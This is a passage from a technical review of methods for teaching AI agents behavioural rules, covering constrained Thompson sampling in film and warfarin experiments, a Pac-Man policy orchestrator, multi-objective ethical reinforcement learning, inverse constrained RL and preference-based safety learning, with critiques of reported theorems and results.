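$$O\!\left(d\sqrt{T\ln K}\,\Big(\ln T+\sqrt{\ln T\,\ln(1/\delta)}\Big)\right)$$

for $K$ arms, with another version that doesn't depend on $K$. The failure probability $\delta$ appears only inside a logarithm, so more confidence costs a slightly larger bound. In $G(T)$ the failure probability is also a multiplying factor. Moving from 99% to 99.99% confidence would make that bound fifty times *smaller*, which can't be right and is probably a misprint.

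Agrawal and Goyal also assume that all arms share a single set of weights. Balakrishnan and colleagues give each arm its own set, and the usual way to apply the earlier result is to join these sets into one long vector. With 100 arms and 10 features, as in their film study, $d$ becomes 1,000. Over 50,000 rounds, $d\sqrt{T\ln K}$ is about 480,000, before constants and further logarithms. The bound is uninformative at this scale, because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and regret therefore can't exceed 50,000.

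Theorem 2 changes the comparator. It measures regret against an agent that knows the true rewards and permissions and blends them with an ideal weight $\sigma^*$:

$$R(T)\le\max(\sigma^{*},\sigma)\,G(T)+\max(1-\sigma^{*},1-\sigma)\,G(N).$$

Balakrishnan and colleagues emphasise that this is sublinear in both $T$ and $N$. However, the theorem can't hold in general. In the two-film example, the agent's regret can grow linearly even if it has learned the films' values perfectly. With $\sigma^*=0.5$, the comparator shows the allowed film, which scores 0.75 on the comparator's scale. With $\sigma=0.8$, the agent shows the forbidden film, which scores 0.5 on that scale, so it loses 0.25 every evening.

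Setting $\sigma=\sigma^*$ doesn't fully repair the theorem, because the proof adds up the permission model's errors over only the $N$ teaching rounds, while the agent uses that model for all $T$ acting rounds. If teaching leaves an average error of about $1/\sqrt N$, as it would with random examples and a correct linear model, the errors would total on the order of $T/\sqrt N$ over the acting rounds. This total would fall as the teacher gives more examples, whereas the term printed in the theorem rises.

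Neither theorem bounds behavioural error. Theorem 1 concerns reward, and the comparator in Theorem 2 may itself break the rule. When $\sigma^*=0.8$, the comparator would show the forbidden film every evening, and an agent that did the same would have no regret.

No sublinear bound on behavioural error is possible for this algorithm in general. The agent draws permission weights from normal distributions whose spread never shrinks after teaching, so for any $\sigma$ below 1, a forbidden arm has some chance of getting the highest score each time its context comes up. That chance may be tiny, but it doesn't fade, so expected errors eventually grow in proportion to $T$. In a figure caption, Balakrishnan and colleagues describe the growth of errors below $\sigma=1$ as sublinear. Error rates may well fall at first, while reward estimates settle, but they then level off.

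### The film study

The first experiment used the MovieLens film ratings. The researchers took the 100 users with the most ratings and the 1,000 most-rated films, and filled in missing ratings by collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's ratings from those of similar people. They gave each user a random age band in line with US Census figures. A table set out which of ten genres each of the seven age bands could see, and a film was off limits if any of its genres was restricted for the user's age band.

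The agent's task was the reverse of the one on the family account. The films were the contexts and the users were the arms, so in each round the agent received a film and chose which of the 100 users to recommend it to. The teacher used 200 films that did not appear in the acting phase, so the agent had to apply what it had learned about genres to new films. The acting phase lasted 50,000 rounds, and the researchers averaged the results of five runs, each with different teaching films. They also ran an agent that was given the exact rule as a mask.

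With 50,000 teaching examples, the results were as follows. Regret is the average per round, measured against the best action available.

| Agent | Regret, examples chosen by Thompson sampling | Errors | Regret, examples chosen at random | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0.220 | 0 | 0.222 | 0 |
| σ = 0 | 0.288 | 322 | 0.289 | 1 |
| σ = 0.25 | 0.242 | 349 | 0.245 | 6.6 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.224 | 525 | 0.205 | 200 |
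| σ = 0.75 | 0.212 | 2,198 | 0.183 | 2,582 |
| σ = 1 | 0.182 | 23,390 | 0.182 | 27,541 |

An agent that ignored the rule broke it in about half of all rounds. With examples from Thompson sampling, a weight of 0.25 cut this to 0.7% of rounds, and a weight of 0.5 cut it to about 1%, with almost the same regret as the mask. Violations rose sharply between weights of 0.5 and 0.75, which fits the arithmetic above, since beyond 0.5 a large reward can outweigh even a perfectly learned rule.

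Random examples taught the rule far better, which surprised the researchers. This is probably because Thompson sampling is designed to find good arms, not to map out bad ones. For each kind of film, it soon finds a few users who are allowed to see it, keeps choosing them, and learns little about the rest. That is enough when the agent only needs to find a permitted user, but in the acting phase, high ratings make it favour users it hardly asked about. Random questions cover all users equally. At $\sigma=0.75$ and above, the advantage disappears because the agent gives the rule too little weight for a better model of it to help.

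At $\sigma=0.25$, more teaching steadily reduced errors with random examples but not with Thompson sampling. As the number of examples rose from 5,000 to 10,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, errors fell from 258 to 31, 6.6, 5.8 and 4.6 with random examples, and went from 572 to 232, 349, 180 and 542 with Thompson sampling. Even the random method needed 10,000 answers to bring errors below one in a thousand. The demonstration paper describes teaching as a parent answering a few queries, but the experiments never test so small a number.

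Balakrishnan and colleagues also write that with 100,000 random examples the agent at $\sigma=0.25$ made no errors and had lower regret than the mask. In their table, that agent made 4.6 errors, and the agent at $\sigma=0$ made none. Its regret at $\sigma=0.25$ was indeed lower than the mask's (0.222 against 0.229), but the difference may be chance, because the mask's regret varies between 0.207 and 0.229 across the experiments even though it uses no teaching examples.

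The agent's advantage at $\sigma=0.5$ is harder to dismiss, because breaking the rule can't explain it. With 50,000 or more random examples, the agent's regret was consistently 0.016 to 0.036 below the mask's. Two hundred errors in 50,000 rounds can add at most 0.004 to the average reward, even if each one turned a reward of 0 into 1. Perhaps, as a side effect, the permission scores steered the agent towards a smaller set of users, whose tastes it then learned faster.

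In this set-up, obeying the rule sacrificed unusually little reward. The researchers assigned ages at random, so a user's age had no connection with what the user liked. When the rule excluded one user who would have enjoyed a film, there were usually others who were allowed to see it and liked it about as much. A recommender choosing films for one particular child can only switch to another film, and the films the child likes best may be the ones the parents object to.

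### The warfarin study

In the second experiment, the rule conflicted directly with the reward. The task was to choose a dose of warfarin, a widely used drug against blood clots whose right dose is hard to find. The context had 39 features of a patient, such as age, sex and other medicines. The arms were a low, medium or high dose, and the agent was rewarded for choosing the correct one. The researchers invented two extra features, assigned them at random, and supposed that warfarin would seriously reduce the quality of life of a patient with both. They added a fourth arm, "no dose", and forbade the agent to prescribe warfarin to those patients. The acting phase lasted 20,000 rounds.

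The agent that ignored the rule broke it about 5,100 times, so the rule covered roughly a quarter of the patients. That agent's average regret was 0.37, which means it found the correct dose for about 63% of patients. Withholding the drug from a quarter of all patients should therefore add about $0.25\times0.63\approx0.16$ to the average regret. The mask's average regret was higher by about that amount, at 0.53, so the rule itself accounts for almost the whole gap. The preprint called the constraint "orthogonal" to the reward, and the AAAI version corrects this to say that they overlap.

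For an agent with $\sigma=0.25$ and 50,000 examples, Balakrishnan and colleagues report regret on a par with the mask and only 1,500 mistakes, or about 75 per 1,000 choices. Their own tables disagree. The figure of roughly 1,500 belongs to the agent with 5,000 examples. Errors at $\sigma=0.25$ varied with the number and source of the examples:

| Teaching examples | Errors, examples chosen by Thompson sampling | Errors, examples chosen at random |
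|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,488 | 211 |
| 10,000 | 765 | 180 |
| 50,000 | 2,705 | 183 |
| 75,000 | 4,752 | 164 |
| 100,000 | 4,714 | 170 |

With 50,000 examples from Thompson sampling, the agent made 135 errors per 1,000 choices rather than 75. It gave the drug to more than half of the patients who should not have had it. These violations barely lowered its regret, which was 0.522, against 0.528 for the mask. Three-quarters of the agent's score ignored which dose was correct, so it must have lost on permitted patients most of what it gained on forbidden ones. With random examples, it had the same regret but made only 9 errors per 1,000 choices.

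Oddly, more teaching eventually made the agent much worse in the left column, although the learned rule still looked good on its own. At $\sigma=0$, the agent with 100,000 examples from Thompson sampling made only 86 errors. Part of the explanation is probably that the rule applies only when *both* features are present, which no weighted sum of two features can express exactly. If each feature occurs in half the patients and the examples cover all patients evenly, the best linear fit gives a forbidden dose a permission of 0.25 instead of 0.

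As Thompson sampling learns, it prescribes warfarin mostly to patients who are allowed it, so it collects more and more examples in which the drug is allowed. The linear model can then drift towards treating the drug as nearly always acceptable. At $\sigma=0$, only permission counts, so a small difference in permission is enough to make the right choice. At $\sigma=0.25$, the algorithm chooses the forbidden dose if its lead in reward is more than three times its shortfall in permission. The lead is typically around 0.6, so a shortfall below 0.2 is too small to prevent that choice.

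At $\sigma=0.5$, even the randomly taught agent, with 50,000 examples, prescribed warfarin to 4,173 of the roughly 5,100 patients for whom the rule forbade it. Its regret fell to 0.39, mainly because it no longer followed the rule.

Both studies used constraints that the researchers made up. The film rule was a table and the medical rule depended on two fictitious features, so the researchers always had an exact answer to count errors against. No parent or doctor supplied the examples. Real teachers contradict themselves and change their minds, and some of their judgements depend on things the context doesn't record, such as how a particular film treats violence.

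### Who controls the weight

In the demonstration paper, users could add teaching examples and adjust $\sigma$ on a screen, and IBM's version showed parents a slider. A slider is easy to use, but its settings don't correspond to any particular level of compliance. With 50,000 random examples, $\sigma=0.5$ led to forbidden choices in 0.4% of rounds in the film study and in 21% in the warfarin study. A parent can't know how often a setting of 0.5 will lead to violations on their own account without counting them, and the agent never observes violations. Ramirez and colleagues raise the same difficulty about penalty coefficients.

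The weighted sum also fits poorly with the researchers' own account of what constraints are for. Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, write that in many decisions people give moral values and rules priority over their preferences. An agent that did the same would rule out forbidden films before comparing the rest by rating. A weighted sum gives rules this priority only at extreme settings or by luck. Rossi and Mattei also describe a logic-based alternative that represents preferences and ethical priorities as ranked conditional statements. The agent may follow the preferences if they are close enough to the ethical ranking, and otherwise searches for an acceptable compromise. This method resembles the switch in the patent application more than the weighted sum.

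The method works best when one person sets the rule and another receives the recommendations, as with parent and child or doctor and patient. On most online services, the same person would do both. That person might express preferences for more variety or less time on the phone, but Mattei told VentureBeat that "if you can express them, you can also override them". One possible remedy is to let a friend or relative control the settings.

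Freezing the rule offers some protection here. The demonstration paper says that constraints of this kind should not change online, so a child who gives top marks to violent films can't teach the agent that they are permitted. But rules set for a seven-year-old also stay in place when the child is twelve, unless the parents add examples. Rossi and Mattei list the society-wide version of this as an open problem, asking how a system's ethical boundaries can change after deployment along with the community around it.

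The four researchers published a journal version, *Using multi-armed bandits to learn ethical priorities for online AI systems* (2019). Around the time of the first demonstration, Rossi said the team had also tried examples that expressed priorities instead of a yes or no, and planned to extend the work to sequences of actions. Some of the same researchers did this with an agent that plays Pac-Man.

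### Feedback while acting

The AAAI paper proposes letting the agent ask the teacher questions during the acting phase, which would address the frozen model. Later work, mostly by other groups, studies several forms of such feedback.

The easiest case is an agent that measures compliance after every choice. In *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints* (2019), the agent uses everything observed so far to sample a single model that predicts both the reward and a safety measure. It compares the predicted safety of its policy with that of a baseline policy before acting, then corrects its predictions with each new measurement. But it needs a measurement after every choice, which an absent parent can't provide.

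More often, people react only to some choices. Agarwal, Gentile and Marinov (2023), in *Leveraging User-Triggered Supervision in Contextual Bandits*, start from text prediction, where the system observes a reward if a user accepts a suggested word but gets much more information if the user instead types the word they wanted. Similarly, a parent who rejects a film on the family account might pick another. The agent should maximise its reward while keeping its average mismatch with what users want within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the lowest achieved by any policy it could choose.

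These corrections give a biased picture, because they arrive only when a suggestion fails. Agarwal and colleagues therefore assume that the agent has a revealing action that always produces the user's preferred choice, such as making no suggestion at all. Using it costs reward, so learning about the constraint competes with the task. They prove that an agent whose excess mismatch over $T$ rounds is at most $C$ must, in some problems, lose reward of the order of

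$$\min\left(T\epsilon,\ \frac{T}{\sqrt{C}}\right).$$

Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, an agent that keeps its excess mismatch to 1,000 can lose as much as about 32,000 in reward, unless $T\epsilon$ is smaller. To balance the two, it has to accept about 10,000 of each, or $T^{2/3}$. The paper's algorithm achieves this rate. It splits a first block of rounds between random actions and the revealing action, then computes the best policy that satisfies the constraint on the collected data and uses that policy for the remaining rounds.

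The agent can do better when users stay silent only if its suggestion was nearly right. Silence is then informative, and a second algorithm reduces both quantities to the order of $\sqrt T$. Unlike the theorems of Balakrishnan and colleagues, these results bound the constraint separately from the reward. But they bound only the signed mismatch averaged over contexts, so a parent could not rely on them to ensure that the agent rarely shows a forbidden film.

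The number of mistakes can be bounded if the teacher gives a correct example every round. In the setting of *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025), the agent responds first and then sees one acceptable response. It isn't told whether its own response was also acceptable, and it can't always infer this from the example because there may be many good answers. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) states that, in this setting, if the true rule is one of $M$ candidates, an agent can limit itself to $\log_2 M$ mistakes over any number of rounds.

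It seems surprising that an agent can limit mistakes it never hears about, but a simple weighting scheme is enough:

1. Give every candidate rule a weight of 1.
2. Each round, choose the option for which the candidates that allow it have the greatest total weight.
3. When the example arrives, discard every candidate that forbids it.
4. Double the weight of each remaining candidate that forbids the agent's own choice.

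The agent's choice had at least as much weight behind it as the teacher's example, so step 3 removes at least as much weight as step 4 adds. The total therefore never rises above $M$. The true rule allows all the examples, so it stays in the pool, and its weight doubles with every mistake. After $m$ mistakes its weight is $2^m$, which can't exceed $M$, so $m\le\log_2 M$.

The rule in the film study was a table of 70 yes-or-no entries, so there are $2^{70}$ candidates and the agent would make at most 70 mistakes, however long it ran. The frozen model made 349 mistakes in 50,000 rounds with examples from Thompson sampling. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the new bound requires a teacher who names a permitted user for every film, and tracking $2^{70}$ weights one by one is impractical. The bound also doesn't cover ratings, since the agent looks only for permitted choices, not enjoyable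 ones. It no longer holds if no candidate matches the teacher's rule.

A teacher who answers every round does much of the agent's work, so other researchers try to limit the number of questions. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (2025), motivated by COVID-19, studies an agent that classifies cases one after another and can pay for a test that reveals the truth. The agent must decide which cases are worth testing while keeping its misclassification rate below a set threshold $\alpha$. The recommender's equivalent of a test would be a message to the parents.

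In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent can ask a mentor for help at any step, and the mentor shows what they would do. Over time, the agent's average loss compared with the mentor should approach zero, and so should the share of steps on which it asks. The agent may never see exactly the same situation twice, so it has to judge how similar a new one is to those it already knows. A recommender built this way could ask about a film unlike any the parents had marked, whereas Behaviour Constrained Thompson Sampling has to guess.

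## Inferring rules from demonstrations in sequential tasks

Behaviour Constrained Thompson Sampling learns from a teacher's judgments of single choices. Such judgments are hard to make in a task with many steps, because a move can be harmless in itself and still cause problems later. It is often easier for people to demonstrate the task correctly and let the agent infer the rule.

*Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) tests this approach on Pac-Man. Three of the four researchers who developed the earlier method worked on it. Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, a rule that Neufeld and colleagues later enforced with a theorem prover. Here the agent has no statement of the rule, only the game's score and a set of games in which the player does not eat ghosts.

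### The Pac-Man orchestrator

In this version of the game, the player earns 10 points for each pellet, 200 for each ghost and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 500 for dying and 1 for every step. The maximum score is 2,170 for a player who eats ghosts and 1,370 for one who does not.

The agent first needs a reward that would make sense of the demonstrations. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a policy that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward under which that behaviour would be a good choice. Noothigattu and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of four features: pellets eaten, ghosts eaten, wins and losses. The method then searches for the weights:

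1. Count how often each feature occurs in the demonstrations, giving less weight to later steps, and average the counts.
2. Guess a weight for each feature, train a policy on the resulting reward, and count the features in its games.
3. Adjust the weights so that the demonstrators' counts score higher than those of the policies found so far. Repeat from step 2 until a policy's counts come close to the demonstrators'.

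The researchers would have preferred demonstrations from human players, but they generated all 100 with a program. They trained a policy with an extra penalty of 1,000 points per ghost, then made 3% of its moves random to imitate human error. The recovered reward has no natural scale, so they rescaled it so that its four weights had about the same total size as those in the game's score.

| Feature | Game score | Reward behind the demonstrations | Recovered reward, rescaled |
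|---|---|---|---|
| Pellet eaten | +10 | +10 | +2.7 |
| Game won | +500 | +500 | +53 |
| Ghost eaten | +200 | −800 | −930 |
| Game lost | −500 | −500 | −225 |

The method correctly identified eating ghosts as the thing to avoid, but it overestimated the penalty relative to the value of a pellet. Eating a ghost cancels out about 340 pellets in the recovered reward, compared with 80 in the reward behind the demonstrations. When the researchers tested the method on games played purely for points, it valued a ghost at 116 pellets instead of 20, although they judged that the recovered reward led to almost the same best policy. Demonstrations show which course of action a player prefers, and many different sets of reward values would produce the same preferences.

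Next, the researchers trained one policy on the score and another, the constrained policy, on the recovered reward. Over 100 test games, the policy trained on the score averaged 1,675.86 points. The constrained policy averaged 1,268.52 and ate 0.03 ghosts per game, or three in total. Its average was 93% of the most a player can score without eating ghosts, so the rule against eating them accounts for most of the gap of about 400 points between the two policies.

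An agent could simply use the constrained policy all the time. Noothigattu and colleagues argue against this because demonstrators may know what to avoid without being especially good at the task, and may never show some parts of it. Instead, a contextual bandit, which they call the orchestrator, picks between the two policies at every step:

1. Observe the context, which consists of a constant and the distance to the nearest ghost that Pac-Man can currently eat.
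2. Choose one of the two policies by Thompson sampling, treating each policy as an arm.
3. Make the move that this policy recommends.
4. Observe the points earned, $r^R$, the recovered reward, $r^C$, and the next state, $s'$. Update the chosen arm's estimate with
$$\lambda\big[r^C+\gamma V^C(s')\big]+(1-\lambda)\big[r^R+\gamma V^R(s')\big].$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the constraint counts, and $\gamma$ discounts future rewards. $V^C(s')$ is the recovered reward expected from the next state onwards under the constrained policy, and $V^R(s')$ is the score expected from there under the reward policy. Without these two terms, the orchestrator would look only one move ahead.

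At moderate values of $\lambda$, the orchestrator learned to use the constrained policy while at least one ghost was edible and the reward policy otherwise. Unlike the filter in Neufeld's experiments, it switches to a policy that has learned to play without eating ghosts. It also records which policy made each move, which was the researchers' main reason for combining policies instead of adding the two rewards together.

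This pattern can fail because the reward policy decides when to eat a power pellet, and it learned to do so partly to eat ghosts. It may therefore hand over control when a ghost is right in front of Pac-Man. Noothigattu and colleagues prove no bound on the number of ghosts eaten, and the only evidence that the agent follows the rule comes from test games.

### Why the behaviour flips

The researchers trained the orchestrator at many values of $\lambda$. It ate as many ghosts as it could at values up to 0.215, and almost none from 0.22 upward.

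Simple arithmetic explains most of this. A ghost adds 200 to the score and −930 to the recovered reward. If only these immediate rewards counted, eating it would pay as long as

$$200\,(1-\lambda)-930\,\lambda>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \lambda<\frac{200}{1130}\approx0.18.$$

The observed switch comes slightly later because the orchestrator also counts the value of the next state. Both value terms are approximations, since each is calculated as if a single policy will play the rest of the game.

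The change is abrupt because the trade-off is roughly the same for every ghost, so if one is worth eating, nearly all are. A fixed penalty on the thriller has the same all-or-nothing effect.

The position of the switch is also somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on the size of the recovered penalty. If inverse reinforcement learning had recovered the exact proportions behind the demonstrations, the same rescaling would give a penalty of about 535 per ghost, and immediate rewards would break even at $\lambda\approx0.27$. A setting of $\lambda=0.25$ would then permit ghost-eating, which it prevents under the recovered penalty of 930.

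### A weight that is large enough

If the rule is absolute, the designer can compute a sufficient weight instead of guessing one. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, start with two separate rewards. The task reward $R_0$ measures progress towards the agent's goal. The ethical reward penalises violations of norms ($R_N$) and rewards praiseworthy acts ($R_E$). The agent learns from the sum

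$$R_0+w\,(R_N+R_E).$$

They call a policy ethical if no other policy does better on either ethical part. Their theorem states that if such a policy exists, then for some weight $w$, every policy that maximises the sum is ethical and earns as much task reward as any ethical policy can.

The proof relies on the task having finitely many states and actions, and therefore finitely many deterministic policies. Each unethical policy falls short of the best ethical value in at least one state. Its advantage in task reward is finite, so a large enough weight makes it worse than an ethical policy in that state. The largest weight needed for any unethical policy rules out all of them.

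In their example, an agent on its way to a destination finds litter blocking the path. It can throw the litter aside, which may hit a passer-by, or take it to a bin, which takes longer. Three policies matter:

| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Optimal when $w$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the litter aside regardless | 4.67 | −5.0 | below 0.52 |
| Avoid hitting the passer-by | 1.43 | 1.2 | between 0.52 and 0.70 |
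| Always take the litter to a bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.70 |

To find the last threshold, the algorithm compares the most ethical policy with the runner-up. Using the bin lowers task value by $1.43-0.59=0.84$ and raises ethical value by $2.4-1.2=1.2$, so it gives the higher combined value once $w$ exceeds $0.84/1.2=0.70$. With $w=0.71$, an ordinary learning algorithm settled on using the bin within 1,500 episodes.

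The theorem covers only optimal policies. At $w=0.71$, always using the bin has a combined value of 2.294, while only avoiding the passer-by has a value of 2.282. An agent that falls 1% short of optimal might therefore fail to put the litter in the bin. A larger weight would widen the gap between these values, but no weight prevents violations during learning, because the agent discovers the penalties by incurring them.

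The weight needed also depends on which states the agent might start from. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applies the algorithm to a simulation in which an agent may have to rescue a drowning person. A weight of 0.53 was enough if the agent always began in the usual starting state, but a weight of 3.56 was needed to guarantee ethical behaviour from every state. With the lower weight, an agent that behaves well in every ordinary run could still behave badly if an accident put it in an unusual state.

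This guarantee requires someone to supply the ethical reward and a model of the task. The Pac-Man agent works without an explicit rule, but its penalty may be too large or too small and may reflect more than the rule.

### Rules mixed with goals

The recovered Pac-Man reward credits pellets and wins as well as penalising ghosts. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, consider this mixture a basic flaw. Metanormative theory is the branch of philosophy that compares standards of conduct, such as morality and self-interest. An action can be right by one standard and wrong by another, so judging whether an agent's behaviour is moral requires a moral standard distinct from its own interests. In reinforcement learning, this means the moral reward must be separate from the reward for the agent's other goals.

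The game's score can serve as Pac-Man's self-interest. The recovered reward mixes that interest with an intended moral penalty, so it represents neither standard. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that there is no principled basis for calling either policy, or any mixture of the two, moral or immoral.

In the original game, the agent leaves ghosts alone, so the label arguably doesn't matter. But the mixture causes problems as soon as the task changes. In a variant where Pac-Man should leave the pellets alone, the recovered reward would still favour eating them. The meaning of $\lambda$ is also less clear than it looks, because even at $\lambda=1$ the agent is partly playing to win.

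Knoks and Slavkovik prefer the separate rewards that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, a later paper by Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, extends the approach to several moral values ranked in a fixed order. Knoks and Slavkovik object to the fixed order because the importance of moral considerations varies. Saving a drowning child outweighs a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise may matter more than someone's welfare. They also object that the ranking treats the agent's own achievement as a moral value and lets it rank above some of the others.

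### Reading prohibitions from forgone reward

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning separates the rule from the task by assuming that the agent already knows the task reward. Anything the demonstrators do to earn that reward needs no further explanation. The method infers a prohibition where they pass up reward that they could have had. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, describe the usual procedure as a loop between two steps, which works roughly like this:

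1. Find the policy that earns the most reward under the current estimate of the constraints.
2. Compare it with the demonstrations. If it earns more by doing things that the demonstrators never do, raise the estimated cost of those things and return to step 1.

Suppose the recommender on the family account knows the child's ratings: 0.9 for a thriller, 0.8 for a horror film, 0.6 for a cartoon and 0.5 for a documentary. It watches the parents choose the film from Monday to Thursday for several weeks, and they always pick the cartoon. They could have earned a higher rating with the thriller or the horror film, so something must rule those out. At least three rules fit the evidence perfectly:

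| Inferred rule | Thriller on a Saturday | Documentary on a Monday |
|---|---|---|
| No thrillers or horror films | Forbidden | Allowed |
| No thrillers or horror films on school nights | Allowed | Allowed |
| Cartoons only | Forbidden | Forbidden |

More weeks of the same demonstrations wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, because the parents have no reason to show the documentary while the child prefers the cartoon. The ambiguity starts to matter when the agent faces a new situation, such as a Saturday, or when the child outgrows cartoons and the documentary becomes the favourite.

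Methods usually look for the smallest set of prohibitions that explains the demonstrations. This avoids needless restrictions, but it also permits anything the demonstrators had no reason to do. For example, an agent that learns from parents what to show their children could allow a documentary with war footage if the parents never had a reason to show such footage. Finding the smallest set is also computationally intractable in general. Just 30 candidate prohibitions give more than a billion possible sets, so practical methods add prohibitions greedily.

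Other methods train a classifier to estimate how likely each step is to be safe, based on its resemblance to the demonstrations, and multiply these estimates over a whole episode. Papadopoulos and Vouros point out that this can make the agent far too cautious. If every step is rated 99% likely to be safe, a 500-step episode scores less than 1%. The agent can also be too incautious when a large reward attracts it to steps with uncertain safety estimates.

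All of these methods can infer a rule when the demonstrator wasn't following one. Parents who skip the thriller because they find it dull provide the same evidence as parents who forbid it. A demonstrator who misses some of the reward through lack of skill can also seem to be avoiding something.

Papadopoulos and Vouros's algorithm, SafeQIL, therefore learns to recognise states that resemble the demonstrated ones, rather than trying to identify the rule. It gives the agent the normal task reward in those states. In other states, it imposes a penalty that grows as the resemblance weakens. It also discourages the agent from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than similar demonstrated states, which gives the agent an incentive to return to familiar states after leaving them.

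SafeQIL was tested on four simulated robot tasks, with 40 demonstrations per task from people using a keyboard. The table compares it with the demonstrators, an agent that ignores safety, and VICRL, which infers a probability distribution over constraints. Each cell gives the average reward followed by the average cost per episode.

| Task | Human demonstrators | Unconstrained agent | VICRL | SafeQIL |
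|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49 | 21.9 / 63 | 5.3 / 34 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392 | 26.3 / 5 | 27.1 / 29 |
| Press buttons with a car | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299 | −14.1 / 35 | −3.8 / 70 |
| Push an object with a car | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245 | −9.1 / 56 | −0.6 / 57 |

SafeQIL lowered cost by 30% to 92% compared with the unconstrained agent, but no method came close to the people it learned from, who had no violations and earned far more reward than SafeQIL in three of the four tasks. VICRL did very well where the only rule was to stay inside a boundary, but in the first task its cost of 63 was no lower than the 57 of an unconstrained agent with the same underlying learning algorithm. Each figure averages only three training runs, and some varied widely. For example, SafeQIL's cost of 70 in the button task has a standard deviation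 of 73.

### Mixtures of safe behaviour

If several people demonstrate safe behaviour, an agent can stay safe without identifying the rule or knowing what the demonstrators were trying to achieve. Lindner and colleagues use this idea in CoCoRL. According to Papadopoulos and Vouros, CoCoRL learns a convex set of safe behaviour from demonstrations with unknown rewards. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members.

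The argument is short. Let $J_C(\pi_i)$ be the expected total cost of demonstrator $i$'s policy over an episode, and suppose that every demonstrator stays within the limit $\tau$. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one demonstrator at random, with probability $\alpha_i$, and follows that person's policy to the end. Its expected cost is

$$\sum_i\alpha_i\,J_C(\pi_i)\;\le\;\sum_i\alpha_i\,\tau\;=\;\tau.$$

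The agent does not need to know what the cost measures or what its limit is. The demonstrated behaviour is safe under every rule that might explain the demonstrations, so the guarantee holds whichever rule is correct.

A plain mixture can't get more reward on average than the best demonstrator. The agent has more freedom if the cost is a weighted sum of features it can measure. Suppose one parent's typical week includes 20 minutes of violence and no frightening scenes, while the other's includes no violence and six frightening scenes. A week with 10 minutes of violence and three frightening scenes is halfway between the two, so it is within the limit whatever the weights are. The agent can fill that week with films neither parent has chosen, including some the child likes better.

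The guarantee concerns expected cost, and it holds exactly only if the agent knows the demonstrators' averages, which it has to estimate from a limited number of episodes. It also doesn't cover switching between demonstrators partway through an episode. If one parent shows a frightening film every Monday and the other shows one every Thursday, each shows one a week, but an agent that follows the first parent until Wednesday and the second from then on shows two. The Pac-Man orchestrator switches like this all the time. Switching does less harm when the rule forbids particular actions, as the Pac-Man rule about ghosts does, than when it limits a total.

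### Comparisons and reasons

Demonstrations take effort, and someone has to perform the task well. People can also teach an agent by comparing two recorded attempts and saying which is better. Preference learning fits a reward to these answers, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers attempt $A$ to attempt $B$ is

$$\frac{e^{u(A)}}{e^{u(A)}+e^{u(B)}},$$

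where $u$ is the total learned reward of an attempt. The same kind of data can train cost models for language models. But preferences mix rules with goals just as the Pac-Man demonstrations do, since a person may prefer an attempt because it was safer or because it was faster.

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, use disagreement between people to get around this. Their users want different things from an agent, such as running fast or slowly, but share the same safety rules. If avoiding violations matters more to every user than anything else about an attempt, they all prefer safe attempts to unsafe ones. Lin and Brown prove that, under this assumption and with unlimited data, a single reward fitted to all the users' preferences ranks every safe attempt above every unsafe one.

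However, this reward also reflects the users' goals. Lin and Brown prove that if one group supplies a large enough share of the answers, the learned reward ranks all attempts exactly as that group would. The required share is between half and nearly all of the data, depending on how the group's preferences differ from everyone else's. An agent that adds such a reward to a new task also pursues the majority's old goals, which makes Knoks and Slavkovik's objection measurable.

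Lin and Brown therefore combine policies instead of rewards, as the Pac-Man orchestrator does. They train a range of low-level policies, or skills, to match the different kinds of user. A high-level policy then learns which skill to use at each step and maximises only the reward of the new task. Because every skill is supposed to respect the rule, the high-level policy doesn't need a parameter like $\lambda$ to weigh reward against safety. The orchestrator needs one because one of its two policies breaks the rule. If each skill is optimal for its kind of user, every combination is safe. Otherwise, the bound on violations grows with how far the skills are from optimal.

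They tested two versions in six simulated environments, with computer-generated preferences. The average costs were 3% and 2% of the cost for an agent that ignored safety. The two versions earned rewards of 0.93 and 0.92, on a scale where 1 is the reward of an agent that knew the true safety rule. Adding the learned reward to the task reward with equal weights gave 5% of the cost and a reward of 0.82, and the results depended heavily on the weight. When one group supplied ten times as many answers as the others, the new method's average reward and cost changed by less than 0.02. The method became less safe when the researchers flipped some answers at random, so it depends on users who agree about the rule and report it accurately.

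Asking people for their reasons is a more direct way to separate rules from goals. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) did this with a driving game where the car should stay off the grass. A person watches two short clips and says whether each is safe. If only one is safe, that clip wins automatically, and if both are, the person picks the better one. A win on safety grounds is labelled 1, and a win for any other reason is labelled 0.75.

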